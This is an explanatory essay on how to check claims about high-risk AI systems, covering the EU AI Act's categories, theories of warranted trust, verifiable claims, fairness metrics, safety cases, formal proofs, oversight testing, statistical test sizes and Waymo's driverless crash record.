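# Trust in high-risk AI: verifiable claims, independent testing and monitoring over the whole lifecycle

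## What counts as high-risk AI, and what is it to trust a system on evidence?

A high-risk AI system is one whose use can seriously harm people's health, safety, rights or livelihoods. Examples include software that looks for tumours in X-rays, sorts job applications, scores borrowers or matches faces for the police. The people affected usually cannot inspect such a system, and often neither can the hospital or employer that runs it. AI assurance means measuring whether a system deserves trust and communicating the result to those who have to rely on it. It includes tests, audits, certificates and the monitoring of systems in daily use.

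A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses the system in its own work. If a supermarket chain uses a CV-screening tool sold by another firm to assess job applicants, that firm is the provider, the chain is the deployer, and the applicants are neither.

### The EU's legal category

The EU's 2024 AI Act has a legal category of high-risk systems. The rules for these systems start to apply in December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). *Article 6*, as published by the European Commission, sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

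An AI system is high-risk under the product route if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I; the Council of the EU (2026) names medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery among the sectors. The law that covers the product must also require an outside body to assess it before sale. In a lift that needs such an assessment, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, but software that only shortens the wait is not, unless its failure could hurt somebody. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council tightened the definition of a safety component in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to exclude convenience and performance features.

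Under the listed-use route, whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections. A tool that filters job applications falls under employment. Credit scoring is also listed, but fraud detection is not. The reasons for listing a use differ by area. For public benefits, the European Commission's *Essential Services* cites people's livelihoods and fundamental rights, while for policing the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* stresses the imbalance of power and the possibility of arrest.

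A listed system is exempt from the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a human has already finished, unless it profiles people. The provider decides whether its system is exempt and has to document that decision. Both routes into the category also depend on the system's "intended purpose", which European Commission guidance explains is the use that the provider describes in its own documents. Classification therefore already relies on what the provider says. Article 6 set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines with practical examples to help with borderline cases, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) were still out for comment in May.

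Other legal systems define high-risk AI differently, and some have no general category, leaving medical software to the health regulator and credit scoring to the financial one. Even within the EU, a system's legal category doesn't always reflect how dangerous it is. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* summary of the deal, the 2026 amendment leaves AI in machinery to the machinery rules alone, but the injuries an industrial robot can cause are just as serious as before.

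### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that people take, whereas trustworthiness is a property of a system and those who run it, namely that they perform as claimed. Public debate tends to confuse the two and then ask for more trust, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls "a stupid aim" in the TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* A campaign that raised trust across the board would help parents who refuse the measles vaccine for fear of its dangers, but it would also ruin more investors like those who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. O'Neill argues instead for trusting the trustworthy and refusing to trust the untrustworthy, which takes judgement about particular cases. Sensible people who are asked whether they trust schoolteachers reply "To do what?" O'Neill would trust one teacher she knows to teach a class to read, but not to drive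 the school minibus. Similarly, "Do you trust AI?" is too vague to answer until somebody names a system and a task.

For people, O'Neill's tests are competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand. Applying them is hard for a reason that O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, gave to an audience of auditors in 2009: the untrustworthy have to hide their untrustworthiness, or their claims fail at once. Outsiders therefore need indirect evidence, and they need it in a form they can use. O'Neill's example of useless evidence is the medical consent form that protects the hospital from liability and that no patient understands. (Her reading of the opinion polls has varied. The 2009 lecture has trust falling while accountability grew, and the TEDx talk finds little sign of a fall. The argument does not need either.)

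Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) define the same distinction formally in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. Trust always concerns a "contract", meaning a stated behaviour such as "this model does not discriminate by race". A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system if she believes it has that capability and accepts being vulnerable to what it does, so she cannot trust it if she sees no risk. Her trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether her trust would change if the system's ability to keep the contract changed.

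Their example is a model with an attractive interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the two go together. But if a user trusts the model because of its interface, her trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse. Her trust may still turn out well if the model happens to be good, but an update could change that. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the related point that trust can be appropriate, meaning it fits the system's real quality, without being warranted.

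The counterfactual test is hard to meet in practice. Few patients can follow how a scan-reading model reaches its output, so their trust has to rest on somebody's evaluation of it, which Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust. The evaluation may be an expert's opinion, results on a test set or data from actual use. It must also be trustworthy, meaning that only a system able to keep the contract could pass it. A patient who relies on a certificate has warranted trust only if the certifier would have rejected a worse system. A lecture on trust that the University of Cambridge has put online argues that every guarantee is incomplete, so some trust is always needed. Evidence can reduce how much people take on faith and shift what remains to places where failure is easier to notice.

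### Why a provider's word is not enough

Honest and dishonest providers will both say, in the same words, that their tools work. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof (1970) used second-hand cars to explain what this does to a market ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car).

Suppose the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every sale would leave both sides better off. Only the owner knows a car's quality. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, average quality drops to 0.375, and a buyer values the average car at about 0.56. At any price *p*, the average quality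 is *p*/2 and a buyer values the average car at three-quarters of *p*, so no trade happens. If buyers could see quality and had the money, every car would be sold, for an average gain of 0.5 per car. The losses from dishonesty therefore include the gains from honest sales that never happen.

Real markets rarely collapse this completely because institutions develop to prevent it. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences, but some of these carry over badly to high-risk AI. A brand name works because customers who notice that they have bought something bad go elsewhere. An employer using a screening tool sees only the applicants the tool let through, and never learns how the rejected ones would have done. The rejected applicants cannot take their business elsewhere because they are not the tool's customers. Akerlof's model also assumes that the seller knows the quality of the goods,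 but the provider of a diagnostic tool may not know how it will perform in a hospital where it has never been used, in which case even the provider's honest claims are weak evidence.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, put 330 people into an artificial market of this kind. Over thirty rounds, participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, either deciding for themselves or delegating to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and lemons were right 15% of the time. Participants who had no information about quality picked lemons about as often as they would have by chance, and they learned little from the feedback they received over the rounds.

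Other participants saw an accuracy label. Every good system had a high label, but so did a third of the lemons. In a pool of four good systems and six lemons, six systems had high labels and four of those were good, so choosing by label raised the chance of getting a good one from 40% to 67%. Under the experiment's payment rules, this changed the expected result of delegating a decision, compared with deciding alone, from a loss of 3 coins to a gain of 3. Participants with labels earned about 24 coins more per ten-decision task. When nine of the ten systems were lemons, the gain shrank to 8 coins, too small to distinguish from noise. Thirty people in that worst market had complete information and avoided the lemons. But they delegated only 58% of their decisions, although they could see which system was right nine times in ten, so they lost potential earnings by trusting it too little.

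The participants were online volunteers playing for very small sums and, more importantly, the labels were truthful by design. The experiment suggests that an imperfect but honest signal helps people choose, at least when bad systems do not dominate the market. Where any seller can issue its own label, buyers are in the same position as Akerlof's used-car buyers, who could not tell good cars from bad.

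### The evidence a system leaves behind

Honest signals depend on evidence, which a system produces throughout its life. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA argues that those who release AI systems should have to prove their claims throughout that life, not just at launch. The stages below overlap in practice, and the holders listed are those who usually have the evidence.

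| Stage | Evidence it leaves | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Intended purpose, foreseen risks, the chosen measure of success | Provider |
| Data | Where the data came from, whom they cover, who labelled them, what the developers left out | Provider, sometimes a data supplier |
| Training | Code versions, settings, records of rejected models | Provider, or the supplier of an underlying model |
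| Testing | Test sets, scores for different groups, known failures | Provider, and an outside tester if there is one |
| Release | Technical documentation, instructions for use, any certificate | Provider; the deployer gets the instructions |
| Use | Logs, cases where staff overrode the system, complaints, real outcomes | Deployer, and in part the people affected |
| Update | Record of changes, results of repeat tests | Provider |
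| Retirement | Reasons for withdrawal, archived versions, past decisions still open to challenge | Provider and deployer |

Standard formats exist for some of this information. Jacovi and colleagues list datasheets, which describe data sets, and model cards, which report how a trained model performs. The split shown in the table is awkward because the provider has the test scores but often not the outcomes, while the deployer has the outcomes but not the training data. A hospital that notices missed tumours therefore cannot easily tell whether the model was poor to begin with or whether its patients differ from those in the training data.

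Evidence about a system can also get lost when another firm takes it over. If a second firm adapts an existing system for a high-risk purpose, the amended AI Act makes that firm the provider. The original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

### Who checks, and how

In first-party checking, the provider examines its own product. The provider knows the system best but also has the most to gain from a good result. In second-party checking, the buyer examines the system or sends someone to do it. A buyer has more reason to look for faults that will cost it money than for faults that harm job applicants or patients. In third-party checking, the examiner is a body that neither made nor bought the system and does not depend on the result.

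Any of the three can run a test, which measures how a system behaves under set conditions. For example, a tester could give the hiring tool a thousand past applications and count its errors for men and for women. An audit is broader. It examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports its findings. An auditor of the same tool might ask who chose the thousand applications, whether the provider repeated the test after the last update, and what happened to complaints. O'Neill describes audit as second-order information, meaning evidence about how well others have done their primary task.

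Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. NTIA notes that it presupposes an independent evaluation. It matters what is certified, because a firm can have well-run management procedures and a mediocre model. Accreditation is official recognition that a testing or certifying body is competent and impartial. Monitoring tracks how the system performs after release on the people it affects, which earlier checks could only estimate.

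In the EU, a conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. In some cases a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for the job, carries it out. In others the provider does the assessment itself, so the term doesn't always mean third-party work, though it sounds as if it does.

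## What makes a claim about an AI system verifiable in practice?

A provider that wants buyers' trust has to make claims they can check. By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether the organisations followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues (2020) asked developers to make "verifiable claims" instead, which are falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. They did not expect certainty and accepted that some important claims could never be checked.

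"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" sorts the mechanisms that could support verifiable claims about AI into three kinds. Institutional mechanisms, such as outside audits or rewards for people who report faults, change developers' incentives and make their conduct visible. Software mechanisms produce evidence about a particular system. Hardware mechanisms include secure chips, which can back up a promise of privacy, and enough computing power for academics to rerun a company's experiments.

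Some of these ideas have since moved towards law. An audit trail is a log of how people built a system and what it then did. Brundage and colleagues found that AI systems generally lacked one and urged standards bodies to draw up requirements. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes tamper-evident logs in a list of compliance checks. Red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, is on the same list, with the 2020 report as one of its sources. Buscemi and colleagues tried the list on software that detects cyberattacks inside Scania vehicles. The red-team evidence came from synthetic attacks, some of which manipulated the vehicle's clock-synchronisation messages.

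Formal verification, which mathematically proves that software meets a specification, has changed the most since 2020. At that time, it was at an early stage for learned models, and verifying ordinary software took experts years. By late 2026, AI systems were writing these proofs for large amounts of ordinary code.

### Conditions for a practical check

A checkable claim specifies a version, a use, a population, a measure and a threshold, because changing any of these can change whether the claim is true. An update can alter a tool's error rate. A model that sorts drivers' applications well may do badly with nurses'. If one patient in 100 has a disease, software that calls every scan clear is 99% accurate but misses every case. Without a threshold, the provider can call any result a success.

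The claim must also be falsifiable. "We take fairness seriously" is not, because no test result could contradict it. Even a true, falsifiable claim can mislead if readers misunderstand a technical term in it, as Brundage and colleagues illustrate with privacy. A developer may promise to keep user data private and mean differential privacy, which limits how well anyone can tell whether a given person's record was in the data. A user may take the promise to mean that nobody can learn anything about her. But if the data show that smokers often fall ill, an insurer who knows that she smokes learns something about her health risk, whether or not her record was included.

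Somebody other than the provider has to be able to reach the evidence. An applicant who suspects bias can compute nothing from her own rejection letter, because she would need the results of everyone who applied. Trade secrets and personal data are real obstacles here, and Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors privileged, secured access to such material. (An auditor also has to know that the model on the test bench is the one in use, a problem for which researchers have proposed cryptographic and hardware proofs.)

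A claim about an AI system is verifiable in practice only if someone can afford to check it, and the applicants or patients who stand to lose most usually have the least to spend. The check also has to be cheap enough to repeat, because providers update their systems and a second tester can catch the first one's mistakes. However, a laboratory that reruns the provider's test on the provider's data can find a miscalculation but cannot tell a hospital how well the tool will work on that hospital's patients.

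A checker must be free to publish bad results, or the good results lose much of their value. Suppose that half the tools on a market are good, and that good tools pass a test 90% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time. If every result is published, a tool that passes has a 75% chance of being good. If instead each provider commissions three independent tests and releases only a pass, 99.9% of the good tools and 66% of the bad ones will have a pass to publish. A tool with a published pass then has only a 60% chance of being good, even though every published result is reported accurately.

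### Turning "fair" into a number

The claim "Our CV-screening tool is fair" meets none of these conditions. A testable version for a supermarket chain that buys the tool might read: "Across all applications for shop-floor jobs at this chain in a calendar quarter, version 3.2 shortlists women at a rate at least 0.8 times the rate for men."

The measure here is a selection-rate ratio, which New York City already makes employers publish for some hiring tools. It quantifies disparate impact, a disproportionate negative effect on one group. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, calls disparate impact the most common metric for bias of this type. The 0.8 threshold comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978.

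Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and the tool selects 30 women and 40 men. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.40, so the ratio is 0.75. The claim is false for that quarter, and the provider and its critics can agree on that.

The ratio of 0.75 is exact for the quarter but is weak evidence of how the tool treats applicants in general. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 0.51 to 1.10, so a tool with no tendency to favour men could produce this result by chance. With 1,000 in each group and the same rates, the interval runs from 0.66 to 0.85, which excludes equal rates but not a true ratio above 0.8. The whole interval would fall below the 0.8 threshold only with roughly 3,500 applicants in each group. A careful claim would therefore also state a minimum sample size.

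The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picked the people who could do the job. Suppose that 30 of the women and 40 of the men were qualified and that the tool picked exactly those people. The ratio is 0.75. Now suppose that 40 people in each group were qualified and that the tool picked all 40 qualified men but only 30 of the qualified women. It turned away a quarter of the qualified women, and the ratio is still 0.75. Distinguishing these cases requires outcomes for the rejected applicants, which are missing. Past managers' ratings could serve as a substitute, but they may contain the same bias.

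A different measure doesn't solve this. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. The CV tool is an example. Let *b* be the share of a group that is qualified, and suppose the tool selects a share *t* of qualified applicants and a share *f* of unqualified ones. Its selection rate for the group is *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*, which equals *f* + *b*(*t* − *f*). If *b* differs between women and men while *t* and *f* are the same for both, the selection rates can be equal only if *t* = *f*, which means the tool is no better at picking qualified applicants than random selection. Where the groups differ in this way, the provider of a useful tool has to choose between equal selection rates and equal error rates, and a buyer cannot tell from the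 word "fair" which one the provider chose.

The overall ratio could also be 1 while the tool rejected nearly every woman over 50. The ratio covers only the shortlist, so it does not reflect who saw the advertisement or whom the managers hired. Deleting applicants' sex from the data does not guarantee that the tool ignores it. Adel and colleagues note that models that predict reoffending can infer race from neighbourhood and address even after developers have removed it.

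### Safety cases

A claim such as "safe to use in this hospital" depends on many smaller claims. A safety case is a structured argument that sets these out and connects each to evidence. Brundage and colleagues note that two formats for such arguments, Claims-Arguments-Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation, are already widely used in audits of safety-critical systems.

Take an invented tool that moves urgent chest X-rays to the front of a hospital's reading queue. The top claim is that version 4, in use at this hospital, does not increase the share of urgent scans that wait more than an hour. Part of the case might look like this:

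| Claim | Evidence | Argument | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool flags at least 90% of urgent scans | It flagged 194 of 200 urgent scans from the hospital's archive | Next year's patients will resemble last year's | A new scanner, or a new clinic that sends different patients |
| Staff read the urgent scans it misses within the hour anyway | Three months of queue records | Staffing will stay at that level | The three months include no holiday period |
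| If the tool fails, the queue returns to order of arrival | Engineers switched it off 20 times and the queue recovered | A real failure resembles a switch-off | The tool could freeze while appearing to work |

An ordinary test report would contain only the second column. The third column makes a safety case worth the effort, because the author has to write down why 200 old scans are relevant to next year's patients.

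Critics object that the method invites confirmation bias. The author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and looks for support, and a tidy argument easily persuades readers. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

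Defenders reply that people make such assumptions with or without a safety case, and that a written argument at least gives critics something to challenge. They want the writer of a safety case to list what could defeat each claim, as in the last column, and someone else to try to show that it does. This is a good defence of the format, but the result then depends on the critic. If the team that bought the tool fills in the last column itself, it will probably list the doubts it can already answer.

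### What a formal proof can establish

A mathematical proof is the strongest evidence a safety case could contain. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. Such work has historically taken experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

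Programmers had already tested the libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Anthropic restated what the fuzz tests were looking for as mathematical properties, and its AI model Claude then wrote proofs of them. The proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries and show that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

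These are close to ideal verifiable claims. They are exact, and nobody has to trust Claude, because a separate program, Rocq, accepts a proof only if every step follows. Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of some targets it could not prove.

These claims, however, hold only for programs that run as a single thread on a mathematical model of one type of chip and of the Linux operating system. OpenNET notes that they don't cover faults caused by multithreading, code loaded while the program runs or malfunctioning hardware. A library can also return a wrong answer without crashing.

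Anyone who relies on a proof also has to trust the specification behind it. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and chip description, and the proof checker cannot confirm that these are correct. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, but a case from an Anthropic project supports their argument. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it matched a formal description of Python. The proof could not show whether the description itself was right, so the project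 compared the interpreter with standard Python on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

Adel and colleagues distinguish verification, checking whether developers built a system to its specification, from validation, checking whether it solves the user's problem. The main obstacle to verifying a model that reads scans is that there is no complete specification to prove it against, because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a tumour looks like. Hospitals use learned models for the same reason.

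Researchers can prove narrower properties, such as that small changes to a given image will not change the model's output. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues judged that such guarantees were meaningful only for a limited range of inputs, often close to the data at hand, and that exact versions took too many resources for all but the smallest real tasks. AI-written proofs may reduce the resources needed. But a model can give the same output for every slight variation of an image and be wrong each time. A proof about software also cannot establish whether next year's patients will resemble those in the test set. Proof is more useful for the ordinary code around a model, such as a routine in an insulin pump that caps the dose whatever the model recommends.

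### Process evidence, outcome evidence and the AI Act

Process evidence concerns how people build and run a system, such as whether the provider has a procedure for handling risks and whether staff have had training. Outcome evidence concerns what the system does, such as how many tumours it misses. Process evidence is available before anyone gets hurt and can cover failures too rare for a test to catch, but good procedures do not guarantee a good model. Outcome evidence is more direct, but it holds only for the conditions under which it was measured, and some of it becomes available only after harm has occurred.

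Buscemi and colleagues show that compliance with the AI Act may rest heavily on process. They grouped the Act's demands on high-risk systems into 11 requirements, split these into 48 parts and matched them with 66 checks. They classed 53 of the checks as controls, which examine processes and safeguards, and 13 as tests, which measure behaviour.

| Requirement | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 7 | 0 |
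| Robustness and safety | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 |
| Transparency | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 3 | 2 |
| Social and environmental effects | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 8 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 4 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |

Some of this imbalance is harmless. Record-keeping is a matter of process, and an auditor can check whether a firm's records are version-controlled by looking at them. But several of the 13 tests are weaker than their label suggests. One fairness test only checks that somebody has applied fairness metrics across protected groups. A CV tool with a selection-rate ratio of 0.3 would pass if the firm had calculated the ratio. None of the 66 checks includes a numerical threshold. Buscemi and colleagues deliberately left specific metrics to each sector, and when they wrote, European standards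 bodies were still drafting the technical standards.

The same check can also mean very different things for different systems. For Scania's attack detector, checking the data for bias meant balancing the attack data, which has little to do with discrimination between people.

Another reason explanations are hard to score is that their quality depends partly on who reads them, whereas a tester can count how often a diagnosis is right. Adel and colleagues observe that one clinician can find an explanation of a diagnosis sound while another finds the same explanation unacceptable.

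Human oversight is even harder to verify, because the Act's requirements concern the overseer's understanding and awareness. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Some of the Act's oversight rules are easier to check. For instance, with certain exceptions, a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A log can record both confirmations, but not whether the second person examined the image.

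Langer and colleagues compare two ways of testing oversight. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an overseer could pass and still approve whatever the system recommends. The alternative is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice and correct its errors. A hospital could, for example, plant 20 wrong outputs among 200 and count how many the staff catch. Because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error, the hospital would also have to count the correct outputs that staff overrule.

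Such experiments need people trained in psychology or a similar field, and the results may not carry over from radiology to hiring. It is also unclear whether a hospital should repeat them after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. Whatever the method, somebody has to decide how many errors an effective overseer should catch. They warn that until a standard does so, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a firm can defend whatever oversight it has as the best possible.

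## What can testing before release show, and what can it not show?

Once a standard sets a maximum error rate, a tester needs to know how many cases are needed to show that a system stays below that rate. The number is small for common errors. If a scan-reading tool misses one tumour in 20, a test on 60 tumours will include at least one miss 95% of the time. Detecting rare errors takes much larger tests, and some errors are so rare that no provider could run a large enough test before release.

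### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a system gets through *n* independent trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system that fails with probability *p* on each use has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing all *n* trials. After a clean run, a tester can rule out any value of *p* that would have made that chance too low, usually below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

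Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester has to count the chance of exactly one failure as well as the chance of none. Writing *x* for *np*, the condition becomes (1 + *x*)e⁻ˣ = 0.05, which gives *x* = 4.74, so the same claim takes about 47,000 trials, or about 63,000 if two fail.

The hypothetical X-ray tool in the safety case above flagged 194 of 200 urgent scans. The upper bound on its miss rate is about 6%, so the result supports the claim that it flags at least 90% of urgent scans. Even if it had flagged all 200, the hospital could have claimed only that it misses fewer than 1.5%.

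The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 uses would get through the 30,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that also depends on how many bad systems providers submit. Good systems can fail the test too. A system that fails once in 20,000 uses, half the rate the claim allows, would pass only 22% of the time, and one that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass 74% of the time. A provider whose system only just meets the limit needs a far larger test to show it.

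### When the arithmetic stops working

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the system stays the same.

Suppose the 30,000 trials are images from 3,000 patients, ten each. If the tool fails on a patient because of an unusual rib cage, it will probably fail on all ten of that patient's images. The tester then has closer to 3,000 independent trials, which support a limit of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

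A test set that differs from real use is a more serious problem, because making it bigger does not help. Suppose one real scan in 100 is of a kind missing from the archive, and the tool fails on a tenth of those. Its real failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, even if it never fails on a scan in the archive. Gaps like this are one reason medical tools often do worse at hospitals that took no part in their development.

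The bound also applies only to the version that the tester examined. If the tool fails on trial 20,000 and the provider repairs the fault, then strictly speaking the new version has not been tested. The provider can argue that the repair affected nothing else, and may be right, but that argument rests on engineering, not on the earlier trials. Even an unchanged system can perform worse after release as its patients and equipment change.

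### The miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Road deaths are rare per mile, which makes driverless cars hard to test. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles such cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Treating each mile as a trial, they used the exact form of the rule above, *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), where *C* is the confidence level and *R* is the chance of completing a mile without a death. With *C* = 0.95 and *R* = 1 − 0.0000000109, *n* = −2.996/−0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had covered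 about 1.3 million miles by the time of the report.

That figure assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distance for cars that sometimes fail, and for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
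| The rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For deaths, the same fleet would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. The argument was not new. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that their report omits two works in aerospace that preceded it by almost 25 years.

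### What the driverless record now supports

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It drove about 74,000 miles there without a human driver that year, so it cannot have had enough data to support a statistical claim about deaths when it started. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, close to Kalra and Paddock's minimum. It drove nearly all of those miles after release, while carrying passengers or going to collect them.

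Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer crashes that injure anyone than human drivers in the same areas (0.67 per million miles against 3.77), 82% fewer in which an airbag opens and 95% fewer that cause a serious injury or a death. Its crash counts come from reports that US law requires it to file. The figures for human drivers come from police records, which Waymo weights towards the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for those that drivers never report. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation.

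The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison of driverless Waymo cars and human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even scratches during that period, whereas human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes, so the raw counts are not comparable. The researchers therefore read the accounts of 736 incidents from several companies and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including any they were unsure about. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

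The agreement between the two comparisons is good evidence, though Teoh and colleagues still relied on Waymo's own incident reports and the mileage it chose to publish. Empty cars also partly explain their result for injury crashes, which was 81% lower, since 31 of the 64 crashes involved a Waymo with nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags open even in empty cars, and that its airbag figures show a similar reduction.

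The record now supports the claim that, on ordinary streets in the cities where it operates, Waymo's service has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver. It does not support the same claim for motorways, which both comparisons left out, or for snow, which those cities hardly get. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so the record doesn't support the claim for them either. The average driver is also a modest benchmark, since the human figures include people who were drunk or looking at their phones.

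The evidence on deaths is less clear. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers in the same places were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would average about one fatal crash every 50 million miles, and would have a one-in-three chance of driving that far without one.

At the same human rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo does not report its fatal crashes separately because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with an expected 58. The upper bound on Waymo's fatal-crash rate is below the human rate if no more than one of those three crashes was fatal, and above it otherwise. The comparison is rough because the human rate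 comes from earlier years and somewhat different areas. Still, Waymo has one of the longest driverless records in the world and is only now reaching the point where it could test the claim that matters most to the public, that its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

The mileage also combines many versions of the software. Waymo defends this on the grounds that splitting the mileage up would leave too little data for each version, but a large total can hide a particular fault. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing, and the company recalled its software in December 2025 to fix this. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents in its file had happened after the date Waymo gave for the new software being fully in place, according to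 an online registry entry, The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query ...*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these incidents would not have appeared in any crash rate.

### High averages and unreliable answers

An average can also hide how errors are spread across questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names or layout. The study tested 18 general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and each model answered every question six times.

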